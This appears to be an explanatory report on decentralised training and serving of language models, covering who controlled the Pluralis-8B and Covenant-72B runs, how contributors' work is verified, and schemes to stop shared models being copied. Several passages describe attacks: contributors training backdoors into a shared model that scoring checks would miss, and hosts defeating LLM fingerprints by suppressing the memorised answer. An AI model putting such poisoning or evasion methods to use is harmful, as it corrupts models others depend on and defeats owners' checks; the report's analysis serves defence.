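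Pluralis also ended the Pluralis-8B run early, after 500 billion tokens. The schedule allowed for 154,900 steps, enough to read the whole 1.3-trillion-token collection. The learning rate was still well above its planned final level, and models usually improve noticeably as it falls. A low benchmark score would therefore be weak evidence about the method, and the loss alone is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

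### What stayed in central hands

Agora, the Pluralis system, depended on Pluralis in the run that Avraham and colleagues report. They describe it as a cluster that no single entity owns or orchestrates, but acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

Pluralis ran an admission service that decided who could join. It tested each machine's memory and connection, checked that its software was unmodified, and assigned it to a stage. It also issued short-lived digital passes, so Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its pass. The service did all this automatically, without personal approval, which makes the run more open than INTELLECT-1. But it admitted only about 60 contributors at a time and excluded most data-centre chips. Over the run, 208 of the 612 clients that asked to join got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

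Pluralis also kept the first and last stages on its own machines, ran four machines in each of the five middle stages, and did all the averaging. Contributors only sent in their weights and received the averages. This was sensible because if an averaging machine disappears, part of the weights goes unaveraged for everyone in its stage.

Pluralis therefore supplied much of the computing for Pluralis-8B. Its machines in the first and last stages alone accounted for 30 per cent of the network's theoretical peak during the most productive period. If its machines in the middle stages had the same chips as its others, the company supplied about 56 per cent in total and volunteers the rest.

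Many of the volunteers were probably not using home gaming computers. About 55 per cent of the contributor nodes had one of two consumer cards, the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. But the median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, compared with perhaps 64 in a good home computer, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. By the end of the run, the most common chip in the network was the L40S, a data-centre card. The run showed that small, mixed chips can train a model together over the internet, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary households can do it.

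Pluralis could have assembled the whole model, because it had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies of the model to cloud storage. Outside contributors could not, because the first and last stages ran only on the company's machines.

Covenant-72B relied on fewer machines from its organisers because each participant trained a full copy of the model. Control lay instead with a scoring program that chose whose updates to use, with Covenant AI, which prepared the text and changed the settings during training, and with Cloudflare, through which participants exchanged their updates. Another storage company could replace Cloudflare fairly easily, but it would be harder to replace the people who noticed that the loss had stopped improving.

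### The price of adding more nodes

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralised run with published scores, though a bigger model may have come earlier. In a March 2026 press release, 0G Labs (2026) said that it had trained DiLoCoX-107B, a model with 107 billion weights, in July 2025 over ordinary one-gigabit connections, using technology developed with the phone company China Mobile. The press release gives neither test scores nor the amount of training text, so readers can't judge how well the model was trained. It also omits the number of independent owners who took part, so the run may have been distributed rather than decentralised. 0G Labs announced that it had begun training the model again in public and would release the weights, which would let other people test them.

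Training would be less efficient with more nodes. Epoch AI estimates, from published experiments with DiLoCo, that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 20 nodes would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one data centre to train an equally good model, and 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much. These figures are rough because they extrapolate a very long way from an eight-node result, and because SparseLoCo may behave differently.

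The cost of spreading out a training run affects who can take part. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that would cost $185 million in rent in one data centre would need six times the computing if spread over 10,000 nodes, and would cost about $1.1 billion. Spread over 20 nodes, it would cost about $330 million, but each participant would have to bring several thousand chips. Decentralised training is therefore cheapest when a few large owners share the run, whereas its supporters describe an open network.

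Pipeline parallelism avoids part of this problem, because adding stages doesn't add copies of the model. But each stage still needs several machines, and their copies of that stage also drift apart. In the Pluralis-8B run, the last stage was the bottleneck, but Pluralis chose not to add machines there because the harm from extra drift would have outweighed the gain in speed. Adding stages would also mean sending data across the internet more times for each passage of text.

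Epoch AI is optimistic that slow connections will not be what limits these networks. It calculates that INTELLECT-1's method could handle a model about 16 times larger if updates were compressed more and exchanged while training continued. Since a larger model also needs more text, that would allow roughly 256 times as much computing, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has yet combined all these techniques at that scale, and most of them reduce the model's quality somewhat. Covenant-72B is a partial test of the forecast, since it had seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and exchanged updates much faster.

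I think the runs so far support only the claim that a network can train a model about as good, or nearly as good, as one that a single cluster produced with a similar amount of computing. That is an achievement, since the ordinary method would have taken centuries. But Llama 2 was nearly three years old when Covenant-72B matched it, and today's leading models solve nearly all of the competition problems on which Covenant-72B's chat version scored 26.3 per cent.

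More computing power would close only part of that gap. The leading models also go through long reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text, while the Covenant AI team included no reasoning examples in its chat training. INTELLECT-2 showed that a network can do reinforcement learning, and Covenant-72B showed that a network can train a model to predict text, but none of these five runs did both.

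## Checking the work that contributors claim

Paid contributors can profit by faking the work, unlike volunteers who lend a project their computers. Someone who sends in invented results instead of renting eight H100 chips at $2 an hour each could save $384 a day. Contributors send back only long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking whether the numbers are invented.

A contributor may claim work it never did by copying someone else's update, skipping some of the training or answering with a smaller model than agreed. One person may register under many names to collect several rewards or to check their own results. Contributors may also send updates that damage the model, by accident or on purpose. Deliberate damage can be hard to notice. For example, an attacker may train a backdoor into the model, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase triggers different behaviour.

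### Admitting only known parties

The defence that takes the least computing is to admit only people the organiser knows, as INTELLECT-1 and Consilience did. The organiser can expel them, refuse to pay them or take them to court, so it needs few checks. Vetting also makes it hard for one person to register under several names, but it does not protect against faulty chips or hacked machines. It also gives up open entry, which many of these networks exist to provide.

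### Paying for better results

Covenant-72B relied on Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one contributor's update and measures the loss again. The contributor gets a better score the more the loss falls. This check takes little compute, because the samples are small and running text through a model takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it.

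The scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a contributor does the same thing each time. The validator therefore ranks a few contributors against each other in each round and updates their long-term ratings, which work much like chess ratings.

A contributor could still copy another's good update and submit it. To prevent this, the validator gives each contributor different text to train on and tests whether the update improves the model more on that text than on a random sample. A genuine update usually does, but a copied one helps about equally on both. In the first version, the validator recorded +1 or −1 after each test and multiplied the running average by the contributor's rating, so a copier's score drifted towards zero. In the Covenant-72B run, a contributor whose update helped more on the random text received a negative score.

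The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of contributors, testing whether each update arrived on time and in the right format and comparing a few of each contributor's weights with the shared model. In the first version, each failure multiplied part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut that part by about three-quarters.

Gauntlet discourages people from splitting their chips among several names by squaring the scores before it divides the rewards. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten chips under one name would score 10 and earn 100 units, while the same chips under ten names would score 1 each and earn 10 units in total. The rule also favours contributors who already own a lot of hardware, which makes the network more concentrated.

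Harmful updates are a harder problem. An update 1,000 times larger than the others would dominate an average of 20, so the Covenant-72B team rescaled each one relative to the median size. Lidin and colleagues accept that some malicious contributors may escape detection, and that one bad update can do damage before the sender's rating falls. A backdoor would probably escape detection. A contributor could train properly on its assigned text and add a few poisoned examples, and Gauntlet would reward the update because the loss on ordinary text would still fall.

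The first live test trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join. The model scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, the same as a model trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps. The network may have used more text, as its developers could only estimate that it processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the ordinary run. The network's model learned faster in the first half of training, perhaps because contributors processed extra text. They may also have chosen settings that lowered the loss immediately, which earned the reward, even if those settings helped less later.

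In that test, the validator with the most staked tokens chose which updates everyone used and supplied the saved copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

### From one winner to pay for each task

Bittensor's subnet 9 also began by paying for results. From August 2024, each miner trained a complete model, and the network rewarded the best one. Quinque and colleagues report that miners produced models of up to 14 billion weights, some of which predicted text better than GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, two older open-weight models. But because only the best model earned a reward, miners had good reason to hoard their models instead of sharing progress, and most of the other miners' work was wasted. Each miner also needed enough memory for a whole model.

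Quinque and colleagues designed a replacement, IOTA, which splits one model among miners who each train a few layers. Gauntlet's test does not suit this arrangement because no miner has a complete update to score. IOTA instead pays miners a fixed amount for each backward pass, the step that sends corrections back through the layers.

A validator checks the count by picking a miner at random, repeating its work from one full synchronisation to the next and comparing the results. Miners don't know when a validator is watching. The validator accepts results that are very similar, because small differences are normal. A miner's score expires after a fixed time, so the miner has to keep working to keep earning.

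Under Gauntlet, a contributor who finds a better way to train earns more. IOTA's miners, by contrast, must follow the recipe exactly so that a validator can repeat their work, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves miners no room to improve the algorithm.

IOTA has a separate check for the stage when miners average their weights. It divides the weights into pieces and gives each piece to a different pair of miners, who both calculate its average. A cheating miner's results will differ from those of nearly all its partners. With 50 miners there are 1,225 pairs, and if 10 miners cheat, 45 of those pairs will be two cheats who could agree on a false answer. To try to prevent this, IOTA tells miners only about their own pieces.

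Quinque and colleagues also proposed CLASP, which sends text through the miners by random routes and looks for miners whose routes keep producing a high loss. They left it out of the first release. Their published test was a simulation with 25 miners that assumed a malicious miner on the route raised the loss by 10 per cent. CLASP would not detect a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged.

### How large a deposit has to be

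Rechecking everything would at least double the work, so a network can instead check a sample and financially penalise the cheats it catches. Long suggests that contributors put down a deposit, which the network destroys if a check finds they cheated.

Suppose a task pays R and costs C to do honestly. The network rechecks a random share q of tasks, and anyone it catches loses both the pay and a deposit D. An honest contributor earns R − C. A cheat earns R with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, for an average of (1 − q)R − qD. Cheating is therefore worse than honest work when:

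q(R + D) > C

This covers people who could do the work. Someone without suitable chips is choosing between faking the task and staying away, so the deposit also has to satisfy:

qD > (1 − q)R

A cautious network could require qD to exceed (1 − q)R + C. This adds the cost the cheat avoids, C, to the expected reward, (1 − q)R, and leaves a margin above both conditions. The table shows the deposits for a task that pays $10 and costs $8.

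| Share of tasks rechecked | Deters someone with chips | Deters someone without chips | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $790 | $990 | $1,790 |
| 5% | $150 | $190 | $350 |
| 20% | $30 | $40 | $80 |
| 50% | $6 | $10 | $26 |

Long objects to deposits mainly because contributors have to supply capital as well as computing power. If the network checks 5 per cent of tasks, each task takes an hour and the checks take a day to finish, a contributor would have 24 tasks waiting and would lock up $4,560 to make a profit of $48 a day. The network could ask for a much smaller deposit if it held back the day's pay and cancelled all of it after one failed check. A single $190 deposit would then be enough for all 24 tasks, because someone who faked every one would have a 71 per cent chance of being caught.

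The formula assumes that contributors can't predict the checks, that a check always detects a fake, that the checker is honest and that the deposit keeps its value. The last assumption is doubtful if the deposit is in the network's own token. If a check detected a fake only half the time, the $190 deposit would have to rise to $390.

It also assumes that cheats want only the pay. With a $190 deposit, someone who fakes a task breaks even on average, so a rival who wants to ruin the model could keep trying at almost no cost. Under the cautious rule, each attempt would cost $8 on average, which is still little for a determined attacker.

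Finally, the formula assumes that the network never punishes honest people. If checks wrongly failed one in ten of the honest results they covered, an honest contributor with a $190 deposit would lose an average of $1 per task, half the profit. Such mistakes are a risk because two honest contributors can run the same program and get different numbers.

### Why identical programs disagree

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

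A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and chips with different designs split them differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences can grow as they pass through a model's layers. If one changes a single token in an answer, everything after it may change too.

PyTorch, the software most developers use to run models, has a setting that gives repeatable results on one type of chip. According to Gensyn's documentation, A100 and H100 chips still produce different outputs from each other with this setting on. Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) removes the difference by replacing the usual operations with its own versions, called RepOps.

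Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a long sum. RepOps lets a chip compute many of these sums at once, because they don't affect each other, but adds the terms within each sum in the same order on every chip. It also rounds the results of functions such as exponentials the same way on every chip.

The fixed order leaves some processors idle. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) found that training a model with about a billion weights took 67 per cent longer with RepOps on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on the older and smaller T4. Running a model with 8 billion weights on a larger A100 took 98 per cent longer. Gensyn has since made REE faster. REE now handles models of up to 72 billion weights, the size of Covenant-72B, if the user has several chips.

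### Settling disputes with a referee

Once honest machines always get identical results, any difference proves that somebody made a mistake or cheated. Arun and colleagues used this in Verde, a method for settling disputes about training. A client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with far less computing power than either finds out who is wrong:

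1. Each provider supplies a hash of its model at, say, 20 points during training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.
2. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ. The providers repeat that twentieth of the training with more frequent hashes, and so on until the dispute is about a single training step.
3. Each provider lists every operation in that step, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
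4. If both started from the same numbers, the referee repeats that one operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

With 20 points at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. Saving a model with 8 billion weights at each point takes a few hundred gigabytes. The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

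Verde accepts the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If one person secretly runs both providers, both can return the same false result without triggering a dispute, so the method works only if the network can tell its contributors apart.

Doing everything twice is also expensive. A training run that would cost $185 million in rent would cost about $620 million if it were done twice at the A100's 67 per cent slowdown. A cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, because it lets anyone confirm a result without a second provider. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work itself, which would raise the cost to nearly $2 trillion.

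Verde has also been tested only at small scale. The largest model in Arun and colleagues' measurements had 8 billion weights. In 2025, RepOps gave matching results only when each provider used a single chip, whereas each Covenant-72B contributor used at least eight. Gensyn presents REE as a tool for inference and has archived its distributed training software.

### Receipts for answers

REE also produces a receipt for each answer, with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output. Someone who doubts an answer can rerun the job and check whether the result matches. Ortega, Decker and Boneville warn in *Introducing REE* that a receipt "is not a lie detector", since it doesn't show that the prompt was truthful or the answer correct.

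REE has a faster check that only tests whether the hashes in a receipt match its contents. That reveals careless tampering, but a cheat could invent an answer and calculate the right hashes for it, and only running the job again would expose this. The person checking may need the same version of REE, because updates can change the results. Parts of the software are proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers, so an independent check still depends on one company.

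*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small differences instead of removing them. After every 32 text tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer and compresses them into a proof of 258 bytes. An answer of 2,000 text tokens needs about 16 kilobytes of proof. Ong and colleagues calculated that a cryptographic proof for an answer of that length from Llama 2 13B would take about 23 days to produce.

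The checker runs the finished text through the model and compares the numbers. This is much faster than writing the answer, because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write it one token at a time. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer differences are too large. Ong and colleagues found that at most 28 numbers differed when they varied the chips and software, and at least 67 differed when they secretly added instructions to the prompt.

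TOPLOC detected every altered model, prompt and number format in its main tests, but its proof shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a small model and run the large one only to produce the proof. Ong and colleagues also found it hard to tell 16-bit arithmetic from 8-bit, which is cheaper to run and less precise, and they expect slight changes to a model's weights to be difficult to detect.

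Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check the work of the untrusted machines that generated INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning attempts. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the run also had separate checks on how machines chose their text tokens and on the data, and a TOPLOC check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. At that speed, a network could check every answer for about 1 per cent more computing, and it would need hardly any deposit to deter the kinds of cheating that the check can detect.

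### Secure hardware

Some chips have a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program is running there. If the hardware works as promised, a contributor can't alter the program, and nobody has to rerun it to check the result.

An attestation alone doesn't show which model produced which answer. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a receipt that ties an answer to the model, the request and the attestation.

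*EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) uses secure hardware only to settle disputes. A provider answers questions on one fixed type of chip, to avoid differences between chip designs, and publishes a signed, encrypted record. Anyone can challenge the answer for a limited time, and if they do, a machine with a sealed area recalculates it. The method relies on somebody noticing a suspicious answer and challenging it in time.

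Secure hardware also requires the network to trust the company that makes the chip and issues its signing keys. Contributors physically hold the machines, so a determined attacker has time to look for flaws. More than half of the contributor nodes in Pluralis-8B were consumer graphics cards, which don't offer this protection for model computing, so a network that required it would exclude many of the people it was meant to attract.

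## Preventing a shared model from being copied

A network can repay its contributors only if people who want the model have to pay the network for it. Suppose a network spends $10 million on training, and answering questions costs it $2 per million text tokens. If it charges $3, it recovers the training cost after selling 10 trillion tokens. Now suppose a contributor copies the weights to a data centre where answering costs $1.50, and charges $1.60. If the network matched that price, it would lose 40 cents on every million tokens and never recover the $10 million.

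The appropriability problem is economists' term for the difficulty of earning money from something you have made. It depends largely on excludability, the ability to stop people who do not pay from using what you have made. A copied model harms the network even if nobody sells access to the copy, because a company can run it internally and stop buying access.

Covenant-72B's weights could not have stayed secret, because every participant held a complete copy throughout training. Splitting the model between machines avoids that problem, but a contributor can still leave, rejoin under a new name, receive a different slice and repeat this until they have the whole model.

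### Slices that stop fitting together

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for Pluralis to make a collection of copied model slices useless. The network keeps changing the slices so that the current ones work together, but a slice copied today does not fit one copied tomorrow. The code and training data can stay public.

1. The network gives each participant a slice of the model, usually a few consecutive layers.
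2. At regular intervals, one machine generates a random transform, which is a table of numbers that scrambles the activations it passes on. It also works out the inverse, which unscrambles them, and shares both with the machine holding the next slice.
3. The first machine folds the transform into its weights, and the second folds in the inverse. The two cancel out, so the whole model gives the same answers as before.
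4. Both machines discard the transform. The next one goes on top of it.

An example with single numbers shows why this works. Suppose one slice ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, so together they multiply by 30. If the random number is 2, the first is multiplied by 2 and the second divided by 2, giving 12 and 2.5. If the next random number is 5, they become 60 and 0.5. The product is always 30, but a thief who copied the first slice before these changes and the second after them would have 6 and 0.5, whose product is 3.

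The real transforms are far larger. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each is a 2,048 by 2,048 table of numbers. Long and colleagues mostly use transforms that rotate the activations without stretching them, because stretching makes rounding errors grow quickly.

A thief who joins at the right moment sees the latest transform and can use it to match slices that are one step apart. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before starting work. Residual connections also make copying harder. They run through every slice of an ordinary language model, so the transforms from both ends of a slice get mixed into the same weights. A thief therefore cannot match the front of a slice to one step and the back to another, and has to collect every slice within three consecutive steps.

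### What it costs to get around the transforms

Long and colleagues measure protection with the excludability ratio, which is the computing a thief needs to produce an equally good model divided by the computing the network used to train the original. A ratio of 0 means the thief needs no computing, and a ratio of 1 means copying the model takes as much computing as training it did.

Their main attack assumes that the thief has every slice, each from a different time. They assembled such a set from Llama 3.2 1B, and the resulting model at first predicted text about as badly as one with random weights. They then trained it further on web pages to lower its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next text token. Lowering it to 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train the same model from scratch, and lowering it to 17 took about 80 per cent.

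In 2024, Long wrote that extracting a model should cost more than training it afresh. Long and colleagues now argue that an extraction cost of even a tenth of the training cost would probably keep out individuals and small groups. Whether it would depends on the size of the model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $185 million in rented chips, so 60 per cent is $111 million and 10 per cent is $18.5 million, which a rival company could easily afford. For a model like Covenant-72B, 60 per cent is about $540,000.

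The 60 per cent figure also applies only to the best training attack that Long and colleagues tried. They describe another attack that would bring the ratio close to zero. If the same text passes through the model at two different times, a thief who sees the activations both times can calculate the transform between them. They think this is easy to prevent, because the network sends text to machines at random, and a thief who feeds in false activations to force a match would stand out from other machines doing the same work.

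But a thief might not need identical text. The activations from millions of ordinary texts form a cloud of points, and a rotation turns the cloud without changing its shape. A thief who recorded the cloud on two days could try to work out the rotation by lining up the two shapes. The published tests do not cover this attack.

The transforms do little harm to the model. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of them to Llama 3.2 1B and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and perplexity changed by less than 0.01 when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which use less memory, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a more precise copy on disk, transforming that copy and reloading the model from it each time. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, but by the paper's error formula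 a year of transforms should also be safe.

Running Llama 3.2 1B with a transform every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the time, 0.1 per cent to the data sent and 10 per cent to the memory. Long and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, on 1.9 billion text tokens. At every size, the final loss was within 0.01 of that from ordinary training, and the transforms added 1.6 per cent to training time. The method doesn't work with some training recipes, including the very common Adam, which stores squared gradients. Squaring loses the plus and minus signs that the transform needs.

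All of these tests simulated a network on a single machine, so they show that the arithmetic works on small models. Slow connections, machines that drop out halfway through a transform and thieves who watch the timing of messages could cause problems that would not appear in the simulation.

### The chance of collecting every slice

Suppose a thief controls a share p of the machines, the model has S slices, and the network keeps R copies of each slice. If the network assigns machines at random at every step, the chance of having collected every slice after T steps without transforms is:

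[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S ≈ (pRT)^S

With transforms, the thief needs all of them within three steps, and the chance is roughly:

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

Suppose a thief controls one machine in a thousand, and the model is split into 30 slices with 10 copies of each. Without transforms, the full formula gives the thief about a one-in-a-million chance of collecting every slice by T = 100, where the approximation gives 1. The chance passes 50 per cent near T = 380, which is just over three hours at 30 seconds a step. Real thieves would be slower, because they would have to rejoin to get a new slice. If each attempt took 5.8 hours, the median wait in the Pluralis-8B run, 380 attempts would take about three months.

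With transforms, 3pR is 0.03 and the chance is about T × 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is effectively zero over any realistic period. However, the result depends heavily on the number of slices and copies. The table applies the full version of the second formula to a year of transforms at 30-second intervals.

| Thief's share of machines | Copies of each slice | Slices | Chance of success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
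| 0.1% | 10 | 30 | About 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | About 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7 | Almost certain, usually within days |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | Almost certain, usually within minutes |

Long and colleagues recommend keeping 3pR below about 0.2, where p is the thief's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each slice. This allows at most 66 copies if the thief has a thousandth of the machines. A popular model needs more copies to serve more users, which weakens the protection unless the network also cuts the model into more slices. Each extra cut means sending activations across the internet one more time. The figures are pessimistic in one respect, because the network can keep each machine on its first slice so that a thief cannot keep getting new ones.

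Transforms also do not protect a model from an organiser that has machines in every slice at the same time, as Pluralis did when it trained Pluralis-8B. Contributors to such a network still have to trust the company not to keep a copy.

### Fingerprinting a model that anyone can download

Sentient gives people the model's weights but still tries to charge them for using it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a model that anyone can run on their own machine but that gives good answers only when the owner has approved each request. Adding a check to the software would fail, because anyone with the weights can find the check and delete it. Encryption could enforce the rule by keeping the weights scrambled even during the arithmetic, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that this would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as normal.

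The practical version, OML 1.0, detects unreported use after it happens. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors put the secret questions to public services, and a company whose service gives the secret answer loses its deposit if it didn't report the question.

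If a company hides a share α of its traffic, n secret questions will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that hides 5 per cent has a 99.4 per cent chance of being caught by 100 questions. Catching one that hides 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 500 questions. Cheng and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and that at least half survived when a company trained the model further for its own purposes.

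The formula covers only companies that signed the licence and let the public query the model. A host that never signed has no deposit to lose, and inspectors cannot query a model that a company runs privately.

A dishonest host can also hide the fingerprints. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the people behind OML, reports attacks that completely defeated eight of ten fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. One attack exploits the model's unusually high confidence in a memorised answer. The host blocks the words the model is most confident about, so the secret answer never appears.

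Newer fingerprinting schemes spread the signal over many ordinary answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports a fingerprint that survived further training, compression and merging with other models. A host might make these changes for innocent reasons, so surviving them is an easier test than surviving a host who is looking for the fingerprint.

Sentient has applied the idea to a family of models called Dobby. According to a press release on DL News, more than 650,000 people took part in a campaign to claim a token of ownership in the fingerprinted model, which involved passing an IQ test. The Sentient Foundation page on Hugging Face lists a version based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can get the original Llama model from Meta, so the owners can charge only for what Sentient added.

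### Splitting up the part that makes decisions

Goertzel worries more about safety than income. He doesn't want somebody to copy part of a powerful open network, remove its benevolent goals and run it on their own. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes leaving most of the system public and hiding one component, the inference controller. His Hyperon system reasons in steps, and the controller learns from experience which of many possible steps to try next. He considers choosing the next step the hardest part of logical reasoning at scale, so he expects a copy without the controller to be much less capable.

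The network would divide the controller among its machines by secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing separately, so no machine would hold the whole controller. To hide the number 7 among three machines, for example, it could give them 12, −9 and 4. These add up to 7, but any two of them reveal nothing about the total. The machines would then use multiparty computation, a set of methods for calculating with the pieces without putting them together, and would reveal only the next step to take.

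Multiparty computation is slow because the machines must exchange messages as they calculate. Goertzel would therefore use it only for the controller, and perhaps not at all for routine questions. The more dangerous the task, the more machines would have to agree before the controller answered.

He acknowledges gaps in the scheme. A single debugging log that records the full controller would undo the protection, as would one person posing as enough machines to form a majority. In a young network, the controller has little experience to learn from, so a copy without it would lose little. He offers a design and some early mathematics, but no test to compare with the Pluralis results. The scheme would also do little for contributors' income if the public parts were good enough for most paying customers.

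### Learning from the answers

None of these methods prevents distillation, in which a customer trains another model to imitate the shared model's answers. Long and colleagues exclude it from their threat model, which covers only participants in the network. Goertzel calls distillation "the real remaining attack".

Cheng and colleagues proved that no scheme of their kind can be perfectly secure against someone who can ask unlimited questions with the owner's approval. They also showed that the number of answers needed to copy the model rises in proportion to its complexity, and quadruples if the imitator wants to halve the error. An owner who wants protection must therefore limit how many answers each customer can collect, but a network that earns its income by selling answers has a strong incentive not to.

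Imitating a model from its outputs can take little data and money. Anthropic says MiniMax gathered 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each were 1,000 text tokens long, they would total 13 billion text tokens, about 1.2 per cent of the amount used to train Covenant-72B, and would cost $130,000 at $10 per million. The imitator could start from a free open-weight model, so the true excludability ratio may be far below 0.6. It is uncertain how closely such an imitation would match the original, and outsiders do not know how much MiniMax gained.

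Goertzel suggests limiting each user's questions, watching for suspicious patterns and making the controller depend on fresh information, so that a copy soon goes out of date. These limits are hard to enforce in an open network, where one buyer can use many names. They would be even harder to enforce under Long's plan, because holders can sell their access credentials to anyone.

A fingerprint can reveal that one model was trained to imitate another. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint made by training a model to arrange its conclusions in characteristic ways on a chosen subject. A student model picked up the habit clearly enough to identify its teacher when only 5 per cent of the student's training examples came from that subject. The fingerprint identifies a copy only after it exists, and someone must then act on behalf of a network with no single owner.

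### Whether a model nobody can download is open

Long argues in his 2025 essay that a shared model can be open without public weights, because anyone could read the code, see the data, propose a model and help train it. He also says this arrangement would be easier to audit than a model with public weights.

Cheng and colleagues define an open model as one that people can run on their own machines, so a model that cannot be copied would not qualify. Running a model locally would let a hospital keep patients' records in the building, and nobody else could change or withdraw the model later. An essay published by OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, also criticises the usual alternative of releasing a model's weights. It describes every capable open-weight model as a corporate release with a permissive licence, which leaves users dependent on the company's goodwill for the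 next one.

Long's claim about auditing is the weakest part of his case, and his later paper contradicts it. In that paper, Long and colleagues write that hidden weights prevent people from inspecting or disabling a model, which could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour instead. Public data and code would help such a group, but researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights.

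Copying also limits the power of the people in charge. Users who dislike how an open-source project is run can fork it, which means taking the code and continuing without the maintainers. Contributors to an unextractable model could take the code and data, but they would have to pay for the training again. Goertzel benefits from this obstacle because he fears what a hostile group would do with a fork, but it is a serious loss to anyone who fears the majority's power.

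A network could avoid some of the conflict by hiding the weights for a limited time, much as a patent lasts for 20 years. Free models catch up within months, so most of the income would probably come early. Publishing the weights after a year or two might therefore cost contributors little. They would have to agree to this before training began, because they would have little reason to publish a model that was still earning money.

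## Serving the model from many machines

Whether a network publishes its model's weights or hides them largely determines how it can answer users' questions. If anyone may hold the weights, each provider can run a complete copy, and the network works as a marketplace that matches users with providers. If nobody may hold all the weights, or no contributor has a big enough machine, the network has to split the model into slices and pass every question through computers that belong to different people. People call both designs "decentralised inference", but a marketplace can answer as quickly as an ordinary data centre, while a network running a sliced model has to send data across the internet for every token it generates.

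### Why a sliced model is slow

A language model generates one text token at a time, and each depends on all the earlier ones. If the model's layers are split across machines, the machine with the first layers can't start on the next text token until the machine with the last layers has finished the current one. Training doesn't have this problem because the text already exists, so the machines can work on different passages at once.

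If a coordinating computer sends each text token through six machines and gets the result back over seven links of 50 milliseconds each, the trip takes 350 milliseconds. One user then receives fewer than three text tokens a second, about half of normal reading speed, however fast the chips are. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) gives a simpler case where two links of 100 milliseconds limit one user to five text tokens a second. By comparison, a single H100 could in theory generate 121 a second with Llama 2 13B.

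Petals (2022) showed that a large model could be served in slices, with each volunteer loading a few of its layers. It reported that one user could get about one text token a second from BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, and up to six from Llama 2 70B. That was up to ten times faster than running the model on one home computer that kept swapping layers in and out of its graphics card.

### Recovering the lost time

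The simplest remedy is batching, in which the machines process many conversations on each trip. With 32 conversations, the seven-link network would produce about 90 text tokens a second in total, but each user would still get fewer than three.

Memory limits the batch size. For each conversation, a model stores data about every earlier token in a KV cache. Prime Intellect calculated that this cache takes 3.35 gigabytes for a 4,096-token conversation in Llama 2 13B. The weights take another 26 gigabytes, which is already more than a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold. Newer models use memory more efficiently, but a home graphics card still has room for few conversations at once.

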